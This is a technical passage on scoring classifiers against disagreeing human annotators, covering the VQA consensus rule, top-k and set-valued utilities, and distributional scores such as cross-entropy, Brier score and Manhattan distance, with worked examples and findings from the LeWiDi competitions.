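The best-known compromise between any-match accuracy and vote share comes from visual question answering, in which a system receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What color are her eyes?" Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 such questions and asked ten people to answer each one in a brief phrase. They scored a system's answer by

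credit = min(votes / 3, 1)

where "votes" is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Three matching people are enough for full credit, and one or two earn part of it.

The official scoring program uses a slightly different version. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it computes the credit ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results. This makes the scores comparable with human scores, since each annotator can be compared only with the other nine. For an answer with three votes, leaving out one of the three annotators who gave it reduces the credit to 2/3, and leaving out any of the other seven keeps it at 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1)/10 = .9. The same calculation gives .3 for one vote, .6 for two, and 1 for four or more.

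The table below compares the rules on the delivery comment. The last column shows the average score a system would get by picking one of the four emotions at random.

| Rule | Annoyance (5 votes) | Anger (3) | Disappointment (2) | Joy (0) | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .25 |
| Any-match, cut-off 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | .75 |
| Vote share | .5 | .3 | .2 | 0 | .25 |
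| Relative credit | 1 | .6 | .4 | 0 | .5 |
| min(votes/3, 1) | 1 | 1 | .67 | 0 | .67 |
| Official average | 1 | .9 | .6 | 0 | .63 |

Papers often print only the simple formula. *StaR-KVQA* (2025), for example, defines accuracy as min(votes/3, 1), so an answer is fully correct if it matches at least three annotators. An answer with three votes earns 1 under the simple formula but 0.9 under the official program, so anyone comparing published results should check which version produced each one.

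The consensus rule works well for questions with several good short answers, but it gives too much credit when the answers contradict each other. If six annotators answer "no" and four answer "yes", both answers get full credit, whereas relative credit would give "yes" only .67. On VQA's real photographs, a system that answered "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71% under the consensus rule, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them.

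Jolly and colleagues also object that a threshold of three makes sense only with ten annotators. With five annotators it requires a majority, and with 20 it requires only 15% of them. *Analysis on Image Set Visual Question Answering* (2021), which used three annotators per question, changed the rule to full credit for two votes and half credit for one. Evaluators who adapt the rule should publish the new numbers with the score, because they reflect a choice about how much agreement is enough.

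As with vote share, a perfect system may be unable to reach 100%, because some questions have no answer with four votes. All ten annotators agreed on only 35% of the questions in the first VQA collection and 3% of those in VizWiz.

### Matching free-text answers

When people and systems write their own answers, the evaluator must also decide when two answers are the same. Before comparing them, the official VQA program makes both answers lowercase, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation. It keeps apostrophes so that "girl's" does not become "girls". It does not reorder words, so "black and white" still fails to match "white and black".

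Agrawal and colleagues rejected measures of word similarity because these often group words that a test needs to keep apart, such as "left" and "right". They could use exact matching because 89.32% of the answers in their collection were single words, but it becomes unfair for longer answers. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) examined 400 answers that at least four out of five people rated correct, but that matched at most one of the ten reference answers. Some questions invited several answers because people could focus on different parts of the scene, as with "Why is she posing for picture?" In others, a phrase could refer to more than one object.

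Many evaluators now ask a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to match items between lists of questions for medical referrals. The model accepted "TSH", a blood test, as a match for "thyroid function tests". To calibrate the grader, three physicians reviewed its matches on a sample of 40 lists without knowing which model had produced each list. They rated each match as full, partial or wrong, using "partial" if the items differed in a way that mattered clinically.

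Comparing the grades of several model judges shows how often they disagree, but detecting mistakes they all share requires a sample graded by people. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what language models know about early literacy, used three models to grade each short answer and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on 92.1% of the answers in English and 97.0% in Kiswahili. These rates are inflated because most answers were correct. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was .773–.897 between pairs of judges in English and .944–.970 in Kiswahili. The researchers found no meaningful tendency for judges to favour models from their own company.

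### A fixed number of guesses

Sometimes a system suggests several labels and a person picks from them. Top-k accuracy is the share of inputs for which the reference label is among the system's k most probable labels. System B's top two labels for the delivery comment are anger and annoyance, so it scores 0 on top-1 accuracy (ordinary accuracy) and 1 on top-2 accuracy.

The value of k should be small compared with the number of labels. Picking three of the four emotions at random includes the reference label 75% of the time, while picking five of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at random includes it 0.5% of the time.

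Top-k accuracy counts a prediction as correct if at least one of the k guesses is acceptable, whatever the others are. A stricter test checks whether the other guesses are acceptable too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* applied any-match accuracy separately to each model's second and third most probable labels and found much lower scores than for the first. Models that scored higher on their first guess also scored higher on the others, so the researchers considered the first guess sufficient as a default score. The stricter test is still worthwhile for a product that displays three suggestions, because users see all of them.

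In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained a system to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs and medical histories. Doctors rarely confirm a rash with a biopsy, so there was often no certain answer to score against. Instead, three dermatologists each ranked up to three possible diagnoses. The researchers gave each diagnosis votes based on its rank and added them up to make one ranked reference list per patient.

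On 963 cases, they compared the system with 18 clinicians who had not helped to create the reference lists:

| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | .67 | .90 | .63 |
| Dermatologists | .63 | .75 | .58 |
| Primary care physicians | .45 | .60 | .46 |
| Nurse practitioners | .41 | .55 | .43 |

Average overlap compares two ranked lists by averaging the share of labels they have in common in first place, in the top two places and in the top three. If the annotators rank the emotions in the delivery comment as annoyance, anger, disappointment and system B ranks them as anger, annoyance, disappointment, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the average overlap is .67.

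The system's lead over the dermatologists was 15 points on top-3 accuracy but only 5 on average overlap. Part of the larger gap arose because clinicians often named fewer than three diagnoses when they felt confident, which gave them fewer chances to include the reference diagnosis. Top-3 accuracy doesn't reward shorter lists. For average overlap, Liu and colleagues removed any diagnosis the system gave a probability below .1.

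Liu and colleagues also scored the answers more leniently, counting a diagnosis as correct if it agreed with at least one of the three dermatologists. This is any-match accuracy with a cut-off of one vote.

Some clinicians in the study answered "contact dermatitis" for patients whose reference diagnosis was allergic contact dermatitis. Liu and colleagues had decided in advance to count this as wrong, since the broader term also covers irritant contact dermatitis, which needs different treatment. Any-match accuracy with "contact dermatitis" on the list would have given clinicians credit without requiring them to make the distinction. Leaving out allergic contact dermatitis and one other difficult condition raised the scores of the system and the clinicians by 2–4% and did not change the conclusions. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered partial correctness. Partial credit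 for near misses is a middle course, but it requires a table of how close the labels are to each other.

### When the system should name every label that applies

If the company wants every emotion in the comment, evaluators can compare the whole set of labels that the system returns with the acceptable set. If S is the system's set and A is the acceptable set:

- precision = |S ∩ A| / |S|
- recall = |S ∩ A| / |A|
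- F1 = 2|S ∩ A| / (|S| + |A|)
- Jaccard overlap = |S ∩ A| / |S ∪ A|, the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them

The vertical bars stand for the number of labels in a set. Evaluators compute these scores for each input and then average over inputs. With annoyance, anger and disappointment all acceptable, some possible outputs for the delivery comment score as follows:

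| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annoyance | 1 | .33 | .5 | .33 |
| annoyance, anger | 1 | .67 | .8 | .67 |
| annoyance, joy | .5 | .33 | .4 | .25 |
| all four emotions | .75 | 1 | .86 | .75 |

Three of the four labels are acceptable, so returning all four scores better than returning two correct ones, because the one wrong label lowers the score only slightly. If the list had 28 emotions, returning all of them would give a Jaccard overlap of 3/28, or .11. When the list is short, evaluators should compare every system with a dummy that returns all the labels.

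For a single input, F1 and Jaccard overlap (J) always rank outputs in the same order, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J), but their averages can rank systems differently. If one system gets Jaccard overlaps of 1 and 0 on two inputs, and another gets .4 and .5, the first has the better average overlap (.5 against .45), but the second has the better average F1 (.62 against .5). Averaging F1 rather than Jaccard overlap favors a system that is partly right on every input over one that is exactly right on some inputs and fails on others.

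When most inputs in a test set have one label, the average score is a poor measure of how well a system handles the rest. ReaL, for example, has only about 1.2 labels per picture. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* groups pictures by their number of labels and averages within each group before combining the groups, so that the many single-label pictures do not hide the results on the others.

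### What a cautious answer is worth

A system may also return several labels, called a set-valued prediction, because it does not know which one is right. A doctor who cannot tell two diseases apart can still help a colleague narrow the search by naming both. A set that includes the right answer should earn less credit than the right answer alone and more than a wrong answer, but it is not obvious how much.

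Discounted accuracy gives a predicted set of m labels a score of 1/m if it contains the correct label and 0 otherwise. When there is only one correct label, this score equals the set's precision. For example, if the correct label is annoyance, the set {annoyance, anger} scores 0.5.

Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, illustrate a flaw in discounted accuracy with two doctors who must decide whether patients are healthy or diseased and have no idea which. Doctor Random picks an answer by chance, earning 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the other half. Doctor Vacuous always says that it could be either, earning .5 every time. Discounted accuracy gives them the same average, although a hospital would prefer Doctor Vacuous, whose results are predictable and who never gives a confident diagnosis based on a coin toss.

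The argument depends on the hospital being averse to risk. If only the total number of correct guesses matters, the two doctors are equally good. Corani and Antonucci cite a proof that discounted accuracy is the only score with certain reasonable properties for bets, so it is a sound choice for someone indifferent to risk.

For everyone else, the remedy is to apply a curve that raises the credit for a correct pair above .5. With x for discounted accuracy, the two usual curves are

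u65 = 1.6x − 0.6x²  and  u80 = 2.2x − 1.2x²

Both leave 0 and 1 unchanged, and they give .65 and .8 to a correct pair. (A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper attaches each formula to the other name.) The F1 score, which pays 2/(1 + m) when there is one correct label, always lies between them:

| Labels in a set that contains the truth | 1/m | u65 | F1 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
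| 2 | .5 | .65 | .67 | .8 |
| 3 | .33 | .47 | .5 | .6 |
| 4 | .25 | .36 | .4 | .48 |

The choice of curve can change which of two systems looks better. Corani and Antonucci tested classifiers that return several labels when the most probable label depends on their starting assumptions. Across 40 data sets, one of them returned several labels for about 6% of inputs. These sets had 2.3 labels on average and contained the truth 90% of the time. The version that always returned one label was right on 52% of these inputs and 83% of the rest. Since every set had at least two labels, discounted accuracy could give the sets at most .9 × .5 = .45, less than the .52 from always choosing one label. Over all inputs, the version that returned sets did better by about 1% under u65 and 2% under u80.

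### Choosing the best set

All of these scores have the same general form, which Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, call a set-based utility:

u(c, S) = g(|S|) if the true label c is in the set S, and 0 if it is not

The function g(m) gives the score for a correct set of size m. Discounted accuracy uses g(m) = 1/m. Top-k accuracy uses g(m) = 1 with the size fixed at k. Without that limit, a system could always score 1 by returning every label.

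A system that knows how evaluators will score it can use its probabilities to choose the set with the highest expected credit. For any set S,

expected credit = g(|S|) × (sum of the probabilities of the labels in S)

The best set of a given size contains the most probable labels. The system therefore sorts the labels by probability and compares the top one, the top two and so on. With K labels, it compares K sets instead of all 2^K − 1 possible ones. Mortier and colleagues prove that if 1/g is convex, as it is for the usual choices of g, the system can stop as soon as adding a label lowers the expected credit. Convex here means that each value of 1/g is no greater than the average of its two neighbours.

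For system B and the delivery comment, the calculation gives:

| Set | Total probability | 1/m | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | .45 | .45 | .45 | .45 |
| anger, annoyance | .85 | .43 | .55 | .68 |
| anger, annoyance, disappointment | .95 | .32 | .44 | .57 |
| all four | 1 | .25 | .36 | .48 |

Under 1/m, B's best choice is to return only anger, which scores 0 if the reference label is annoyance. Under u65 and u80, its best choice is to return both anger and annoyance, which scores .65 and .8 respectively. System A, which is 90% sure of annoyance, should return that label alone under all three scores.

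Under discounted accuracy, a larger set never has a higher expected credit than the single most probable label, because the expected credit under 1/m is the average probability of the labels in the set, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. Mortier and colleagues give the example of a hundred labels, ten of which have a probability of .1 each. Naming all ten is more helpful than naming one of them at random, yet both have an expected credit of .1. They conclude that g(m), the credit for a correct set of m labels, should be greater than 1/m whenever the set has more than one label.

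When the choice is between one label and two, the rule only compares the two largest probabilities, p₁ and p₂. The pair is better if p₂/p₁ is greater than (1 − g(2))/g(2), which is .54 for u65 and .25 for u80. A user who adopts u80 therefore considers a second label worth reading if it is more than a quarter as likely as the first. Some users will find this easier to judge than the value .8.

How fast g should fall also depends on the number of possible labels. Heid, Wever and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction*, studied a system that marks the grammatical role of each word in medieval German legal texts. Even experts are unsure about some words. The word for "is" in one sentence could be either of two kinds of verb, for example. Heid and colleagues use

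g(m) = 1 − ((m − 1)/(K − 1))^β

where K is the number of possible labels and a larger β makes the penalty for small sets milder. They found that sets made the tagging more precise and robust, especially for words that did not occur in the training data. But the formula can be very lenient when K is large. With 90 possible tags and β = 1, a set of ten tags that includes the right one still earns .90, although an editor who has to choose among ten tags has received little help. With the four emotions and β = 1, a correct pair earns .67 and the full list earns nothing.

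More recent work has combined u65 and u80 into one family with a single setting, α. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, write it as

g(m) = (α + (1 − α)/m) / m

This is discounted accuracy when α = 1, u65 when α = 1.6, and u80 when α = 2.2. A correct pair earns (1 + α)/4, which is full credit at α = 3. Tran and colleagues prove that for any α between 1 and 3, credits stay between 0 and 1, sets of every size can be the best choice for some probabilities, and the stopping rule works. Raising α can add labels to the best set but never removes one. For the delivery comment, system B adds annoyance to its answer once α exceeds about 1.12, while system A adds anger only above 2.6.

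They also extend the family to tasks in which some wrong labels deserve partial credit. In 2012, Corani and Antonucci had described how to compare single labels with sets when some errors are worse than others as an open problem. Tran and colleagues add up the credit that each label in the set would earn on its own and multiply the sum by g(m). To find the best set, the system computes the expected credit of each label, sorts the labels by it, and adds them one at a time until the set's expected score stops rising. The largest safe value of α is no longer always 3, but an algorithm can compute it from the credits. In one of their examples, a drone inspects crops and calls an expert when it suspects a disease. If the farm employs one expert per type of plant, naming the wrong disease of the right plant still brings the right expert.

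All set utilities of this kind assume that only one label is true and that the set includes others because of uncertainty about which one it is. If annoyance and anger are both fair descriptions of the comment, the answer {annoyance, anger} is fully correct, but u65 would give it only .65. Jaccard overlap with the acceptable set gives it full credit if those are the only two acceptable labels. If instead the customer has one state of mind that the annotators can only guess at, their votes can be used as probabilities for the true label. The pair has 80% of the votes, so its expected credit under u65 is .52, compared with .5 for annoyance alone.

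## Comparing predicted probabilities with the spread of human judgements

Accuracy ignores everything in a system's probabilities except which one is largest. Resnik and Yarowsky (1997), in *A Perspective on Word Sense Disambiguation Methods and Their Evaluation*, illustrated the loss with programs that pick the sense of an ambiguous word. In a sentence about someone who "bought an interest" in a company, "interest" means a stake or share. Four imaginary systems give these probabilities:

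| Sense of "interest" | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid on a loan | .47 | .85 | .28 | 1 |
| Stake or share (correct) | .42 | .05 | .24 | 0 |
| Benefit or advantage | .06 | .05 | .24 | 0 |
| Curiosity | .05 | .05 | .24 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log penalty in bits | 1.25 | 4.32 | 2.06 | infinite |

All four systems rank the loan sense first, so each scores zero on accuracy. But system 1 nearly had the right answer, system 3 was close to guessing, and systems 2 and 4 were confident in the wrong sense. The log score, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, distinguishes them. It rises by one bit each time that probability halves, and its average over a test set is the cross-entropy.

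Resnik and Yarowsky recommended cross-entropy especially where several fine-grained senses may be correct and nobody could guess which one the annotator chose. They also recommended it because a probability of 0 for the true sense permanently rules that sense out if a speech recogniser or search engine uses the classifier's probabilities in its own calculations.

Their formula still needs one right label per input. If the label for the delivery comment is annoyance, system A scores −log₂ .9 = .15 bits and system B scores 1.32, where lower is better, so A does better on log score as well as accuracy. B does better only when the evaluator also replaces the reference label with the votes.

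### Six ways to compare two lists of shares

Let pₖ be the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ the probability that the system gives it. The usual scores for one input are:

- cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)
- Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m is the average of p and q
- Brier score = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²
- Manhattan distance = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|
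- soft accuracy = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ)

Higher is better for soft accuracy, and lower is better for the other five. Evaluators average each score over the test set. The table shows the scores for the delivery comment, which five annotators labelled annoyance, three anger and two disappointment. System C's answer, "joy", counts as a probability of 1 for that emotion. The table also includes a system that gives every emotion a probability of .25.

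| | A | B | C | .25 for each | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft accuracy | .6 | .8 | 0 | .7 | 1 |
| Manhattan distance | .8 | .4 | 2 | .6 | 0 |
| Brier score | .24 | .045 | 1.38 | .13 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy (bits) | infinite | 1.67 | infinite | 2 | 1.49 |
| KL divergence (bits) | infinite | .19 | infinite | .51 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | .18 | .05 | 1 | .16 | 0 |

Every score ranks B above A, although accuracy marks B wrong and A right. Even the system that gives every emotion the same probability beats A here, because A put 90% on an emotion that half of the annotators chose. On a comment that everyone found annoying, A would have a soft accuracy of .9 and the uniform system only .25.

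Cross-entropy against the votes is the average log penalty over the ten annotators. Two of them chose disappointment, to which A gave a probability of 0, so A's average is infinite. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the votes, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which measures how evenly they are spread. It is 1.49 bits for this comment and would be 0 if all the annotators agreed. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus this entropy, so predictions that exactly match the votes always score 0.

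The order of p and q matters in KL divergence. With the two swapped, A scores .60 and B's score is infinite, because B gave 5% to joy and no annotator chose it. The version that starts from the votes is infinite when the system gives 0 to a label that some annotator chose, while the swapped version is infinite when the system gives any probability to a label that no annotator chose. Both versions are 0 when the system matches the votes exactly and positive otherwise. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* rightly recommends the version that starts from the votes, but is mistaken in claiming that the swapped version is lowest when the system puts everything on the most popular label. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite scores by comparing each list with the average of the two, and logarithms to base 2 keep it between 0 and 1.

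Soft accuracy equals 1 − Manhattan distance/2 whenever the predicted probabilities and the proportions of human judgements each add up to 1. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions (2024)* reports Manhattan distance beside a score called DistCE, which is exactly half of it. In both pairs, one score can be calculated from the other, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

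Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, took soft accuracy from the study of satellite images, where a single area may be partly water and partly land. They prefer it because it is easy to explain as the proportion of human judgements that the system predicted correctly. B's score of .8 means that 80% of its probability matched the spread of the votes. If every vote is unanimous and the system always gives one label a probability of 1, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

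*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE) (2026)* points out that the Brier score also extends easily from single right answers to vote shares. Some papers on yes/no tasks add up the squared differences for both labels, while others count only one label, which halves the score. Published scores are therefore directly comparable only if the papers used the same version.

### Soft F1 and entropy correlation

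Soft accuracy can hide a failure on a rare label, as ordinary accuracy can. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore also define soft macro F1. For each label, it divides twice the overlap, added up over the whole test set, by the total of the vote shares and the predicted probabilities:

soft F1 for label k = 2 Σᵢ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ) / Σᵢ (pᵢₖ + qᵢₖ)

Soft macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the labels' soft F1 scores. Suppose a test set consists of the delivery comment and a comment that all ten annotators call joyful, and A and B both give joy a probability of 1 for the second comment. Their soft accuracies are then .8 and .9, but their soft macro F1 scores are .55 and .83. A gave disappointment no probability, so its F1 for that label is 0, and the label counts for a quarter of the macro score even though it received only a tenth of the votes.

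If annotators select every label that fits, the vote shares no longer add up to 1. Soft micro F1 handles this by pooling all labels and inputs before dividing. In the earlier example, where the group selected annoyance nine times, anger eight times and disappointment four times, a system that gave the four emotions .9, .6, .2 and .1 would score 2 × 1.7/(2.1 + 1.8) = .87. When the shares add up to 1, soft micro F1 equals soft accuracy.

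Entropy correlation measures whether the system is less certain about inputs on which people disagree more. The evaluator computes the entropy of the votes and of the system's probabilities for each input, then correlates the two over the test set. For the delivery comment, the entropy is 1.49 bits for the votes, 0.47 for A and 1.60 for B.

Entropy doesn't depend on which label receives which share. A system that gave joy .5, disappointment .3 and anger .2 would have exactly the right entropy for the delivery comment, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. Entropy correlation is useful for deciding which comments a person should check, but it has to be used with a score that compares the labels. Correlation also ignores the overall level of uncertainty, so a system can score 1 while being too confident about every input. The 2024 temperature study measures that level with the average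 absolute difference between the system's entropy and the entropy of the human judgements, which is 1.02 bits for A and .11 for B.

### What accuracy leaves out in practice

Classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can differ on these scores. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* trained classifiers on politeness ratings, using either the majority label or the full vote shares as the target. Accuracy was 52.00% with the majority label and 51.98% with the vote shares, but training on the vote shares reduced KL divergence from .430 to .361.

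*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition (2026)* made a similar comparison for emotions in recorded speech. Training on vote shares instead of single labels raised macro recall only from .731 to .736, but it reduced KL divergence from 1.223 to .510 and the Brier score from .236 to .162. On recordings where two emotions tied for the most votes, training on vote shares lowered macro recall. Only one of the tied emotions counted as correct in the test set, so a system that split its probability between them could get no credit for choosing the other.

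### Why honest probabilities should earn the best score

A score for predicted probabilities should not reward a system for reporting anything other than its actual estimates. A scoring rule is proper if a system gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimates, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The plain probability given to the right label is not a proper score. Suppose a randomly chosen person would call the comment annoyed with probability .5, angry with .3 and disappointed with .2. A system that reports those probabilities has an expected score of .5 × .5 + .3 × .3 + .2 × .2 = .38, while a system that puts all its probability on annoyed has an expected score of .5. The expected score is an average of the three true probabilities, weighted by the reported ones, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest.

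Resnik and Yarowsky suggested this score for systems whose probabilities are poor or missing. It avoids infinite penalties, but it encourages a well-informed system to overstate its certainty. Kurniawan and colleagues rejected a version of soft accuracy that multiplies pₖ and qₖ instead of taking the smaller of the two, because even a perfect match could score less than 1. For the delivery comment, a perfect match would score the same .38.

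The log score is strictly proper. Its expected penalty is the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of p plus the KL divergence, and only the KL divergence depends on the report. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1,

Σ pₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σ pₖ(qₖ/pₖ − 1) = Σ qₖ − 1 ≤ 0

where the sums run over labels with pₖ above 0. The left side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, in units of ln 2. KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is 0 only if qₖ = pₖ for every label.

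For the Brier score, suppose one person gives a label j, and count that as a share of 1 for j and 0 for every other label. The expected score over all people is

Σ (qₖ − pₖ)² + 1 − Σ pₖ²

The system's predictions affect only the first term, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities match the shares of human judgements and positive otherwise. With shares of .5, .3 and .2, matching predictions have an expected Brier score of .62, while putting all the probability on annoyance gives an expected score of 1.00.

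### When each input has only a few votes

Soft accuracy and Manhattan distance give their best scores when the system's probabilities match the vote shares exactly. This makes them adequate measures if the votes come from everyone whose opinion matters. They may not be adequate with a small sample, because the vote shares vary by chance and the system has to report its probabilities without knowing the votes.

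Take the extreme case of one annotator per input and a yes/no question, "Is this comment angry?" Suppose that 30% of all potential annotators would answer yes. The observed share is then 1 for 30% of such comments and 0 for the rest. The expected scores are:

| Reported probability of "yes" | Soft accuracy | Manhattan distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 (the true share) | .58 | .84 | .42 |
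| 0 | .70 | .60 | .60 |

Under soft accuracy and Manhattan distance, the best report is 0. Under the Brier score, it is .3.

The difference arises because the median of the observed shares minimizes the average absolute distance, while the mean minimizes the average squared distance. The mean equals the true share for any number of annotators, but the median may not. For a yes/no question, reporting a 0% chance of "yes" gives the best expected Manhattan distance whenever the annotators are more likely than not to cast no "yes" votes. That happens if the true share of "yes" is below about 21% with three annotators, 13% with five and 7% with ten. A system tuned on a small panel of annotators with absolute-distance scores therefore learns to leave out minority readings.

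With cross-entropy, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true shares, however many annotators there are, because that expected score depends only on the average of the observed shares. Jensen–Shannon divergence loses part of this protection. With one annotator and a true share of .3, the best report is about .18. Euclidean distance, the square root of the Brier score for each input, loses the protection too, because for two labels it equals Manhattan distance divided by √2, and Manhattan distance has the same flaw.

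In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) asked three native speakers whether each of 2,149 comments in Egyptian Arabic was sexist. All three answered no for 50.4% of the comments, so the median share of "sexist" votes per comment is 0, while the mean is about .35. A system that gives every comment the same probability would therefore get its best Manhattan distance with a probability of 0 and its best Brier score with a probability of about .35.

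*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) compares six systems on four collections of abusive or offensive text. On all four, the same system had the best cross-entropy and Brier score but not the best Manhattan distance. On posts about Brexit, where non-hateful posts outnumber hateful ones by about ten to one, it came fifth on Manhattan distance. This is probably because Manhattan distance favours medians, but that has not been proven. The results table also includes a Manhattan distance of 4.81, although the maximum is 2, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

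The Brier score still includes sampling noise when there are few votes. If the true shares for the delivery comment were .5, .3 and .2, even a system that reported them exactly would have an expected Brier score of .62/10 = .062 against the votes of ten new annotators. B's score of .045 is lower than that, so ten votes on one comment cannot show that B is imperfect. On average, the noise adds the same amount to every system's score, but it makes small differences between systems hard to trust on small test sets.

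A developer can report soft accuracy without training a system to maximise it. Kurniawan and colleagues tried 14 training methods on six datasets. Training with ordinary log loss on the individual annotations or on the vote shares gave the best results across the scores, beating training directly on soft F1 or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### The dispute over cross-entropy

Much of the argument about these scores took place in Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of public competitions to predict how annotators' votes will split. The 2021 and 2023 competitions used cross-entropy. *SemEval-2023 Task 11 (2023)*, the organisers' report on the second one, argued that cross-entropy suits subjective tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, better than F1 does. The two scores ranked the teams similarly but not identically, and the organisers attributed the differences to cross-entropy's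 better treatment of disagreement.

They also acknowledged two limitations of cross-entropy. First, its best possible value is the entropy of the votes, so a perfect system scores worse on a collection with more disagreement, and figures from different collections are not comparable. Subtracting that entropy, which gives KL divergence, solves this problem. Second, predictions that are equally far from the annotators' distribution can receive different penalties. If 80% of annotators answer yes, predictions of .7 and .9 have KL divergences of .04 and .06 bits. The overconfident prediction is penalized more because it comes closer to ruling out the minority answer.

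Rizzi and colleagues argued in 2024 that this behaviour is counterintuitive in a score for disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rizzi's group found Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for tasks with two labels, and warned that none of the scores they examined compared systems fairly on tasks with more labels. Manhattan distance gives two equal misses of .1 the same penalty, but whether it should depends on the use. A company may well want a heavier penalty for overconfidence if it never hears about a minority reading because the system gave it a probability of 0.

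The 2025 competition replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for numerical ratings. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. Teams predicted vote shares for irony in nine languages, sarcasm rated from 1 to 6, paraphrases rated from −5 to 5, and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table shows the three leading teams and two baselines. One baseline predicts the most common set of vote shares in the training data for every input, and the other predicts at random. Lower scores are better in every column.

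| | Irony (Manhattan) | Inference (Manhattan) | Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | Paraphrase (Wasserstein) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | .422 | .449 | .746 | 1.200 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | .469 | .382 | .792 | 1.120 | 2.75 |
| twinhter | .447 | .233 | .835 | .983 | 3 |
| Most common shares | .518 | .595 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 7.25 |
| Random | .687 | .676 | 1.543 | 3.350 | 9.5 |

For a task with two labels, half the Manhattan distance is the average error in the vote share. The winning system's prediction for the share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline that ignores the input. That is a modest lead for the best systems available for the task in 2025. The three leading teams all predicted each annotator's answer, then added up the answers to get vote shares.

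Leonardelli and colleagues judged the new distances intuitive and robust. They noted that the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the rating scale, so its values are not comparable across collections, and that how best to evaluate numerical ratings remains open. The choice of score can also shape the systems, as when one team, PromotionGo, trained its system to minimise Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place on irony with a score of .428. The irony collection has about five annotators per input, few enough for Manhattan distance to favour predictions that leave out small minorities of annotators.

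Bazaid and Zubiaga had a more practical reason to avoid cross-entropy. Their full collection has 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They asked language models how many of the three annotators had called each comment sexist, so a model could only answer 0, 1, 2 or 3. If it answers 0 and one annotator said yes, the cross-entropy is infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by clipping, which replaces 0 with a small constant, but the score then depends mostly on the constant. For that comment, the same answer gets a penalty of about 2.2 bits with a constant of .01, 6.6 with .000001 and 13.3 with 10⁻¹².

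In the running example, clipping with the same three constants gives system A a cross-entropy of 2.4, 5.1 and 9.0 bits. A still scores worse than B, but with a tiny constant, a few predicted probabilities of zero can outweigh all the other items in a test set.

Bazaid and Zubiaga used Manhattan distance, partly because it is twice the error in the share of "sexist" votes. The Brier score would also have avoided the clipping problem. With three annotators, a system can improve its expected Manhattan distance by reporting probabilities that differ from its actual estimates, but it can't improve its expected Brier score that way. Cross-entropy makes sense if giving a possible answer a probability of 0 is a serious failure and the systems produce real probabilities. An evaluator who uses it should publish the clipping constant.

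### Reading soft accuracy beside Jensen–Shannon divergence

To put Jensen–Shannon divergence on the same footing as soft accuracy, Kurniawan and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that 1 is perfect. They prove that

soft accuracy ≤ 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence

for any votes and any predictions. Their proof uses a bound that Lin published in 1991, but a direct argument is short. Take one label with vote share p and predicted probability q, and let x = p/(p + q). The label adds

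(p + q)/2 × (1 − h(x))

to the divergence, where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The curve h is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, reaches 1 at x = ½ and bends downwards, so it never falls below the two straight lines joining those points. Therefore h(x) is at least 2 min(x, 1 − x), and the label adds at most (p + q)/2 − min(p, q). Adding up all the labels gives 1 minus the soft accuracy.

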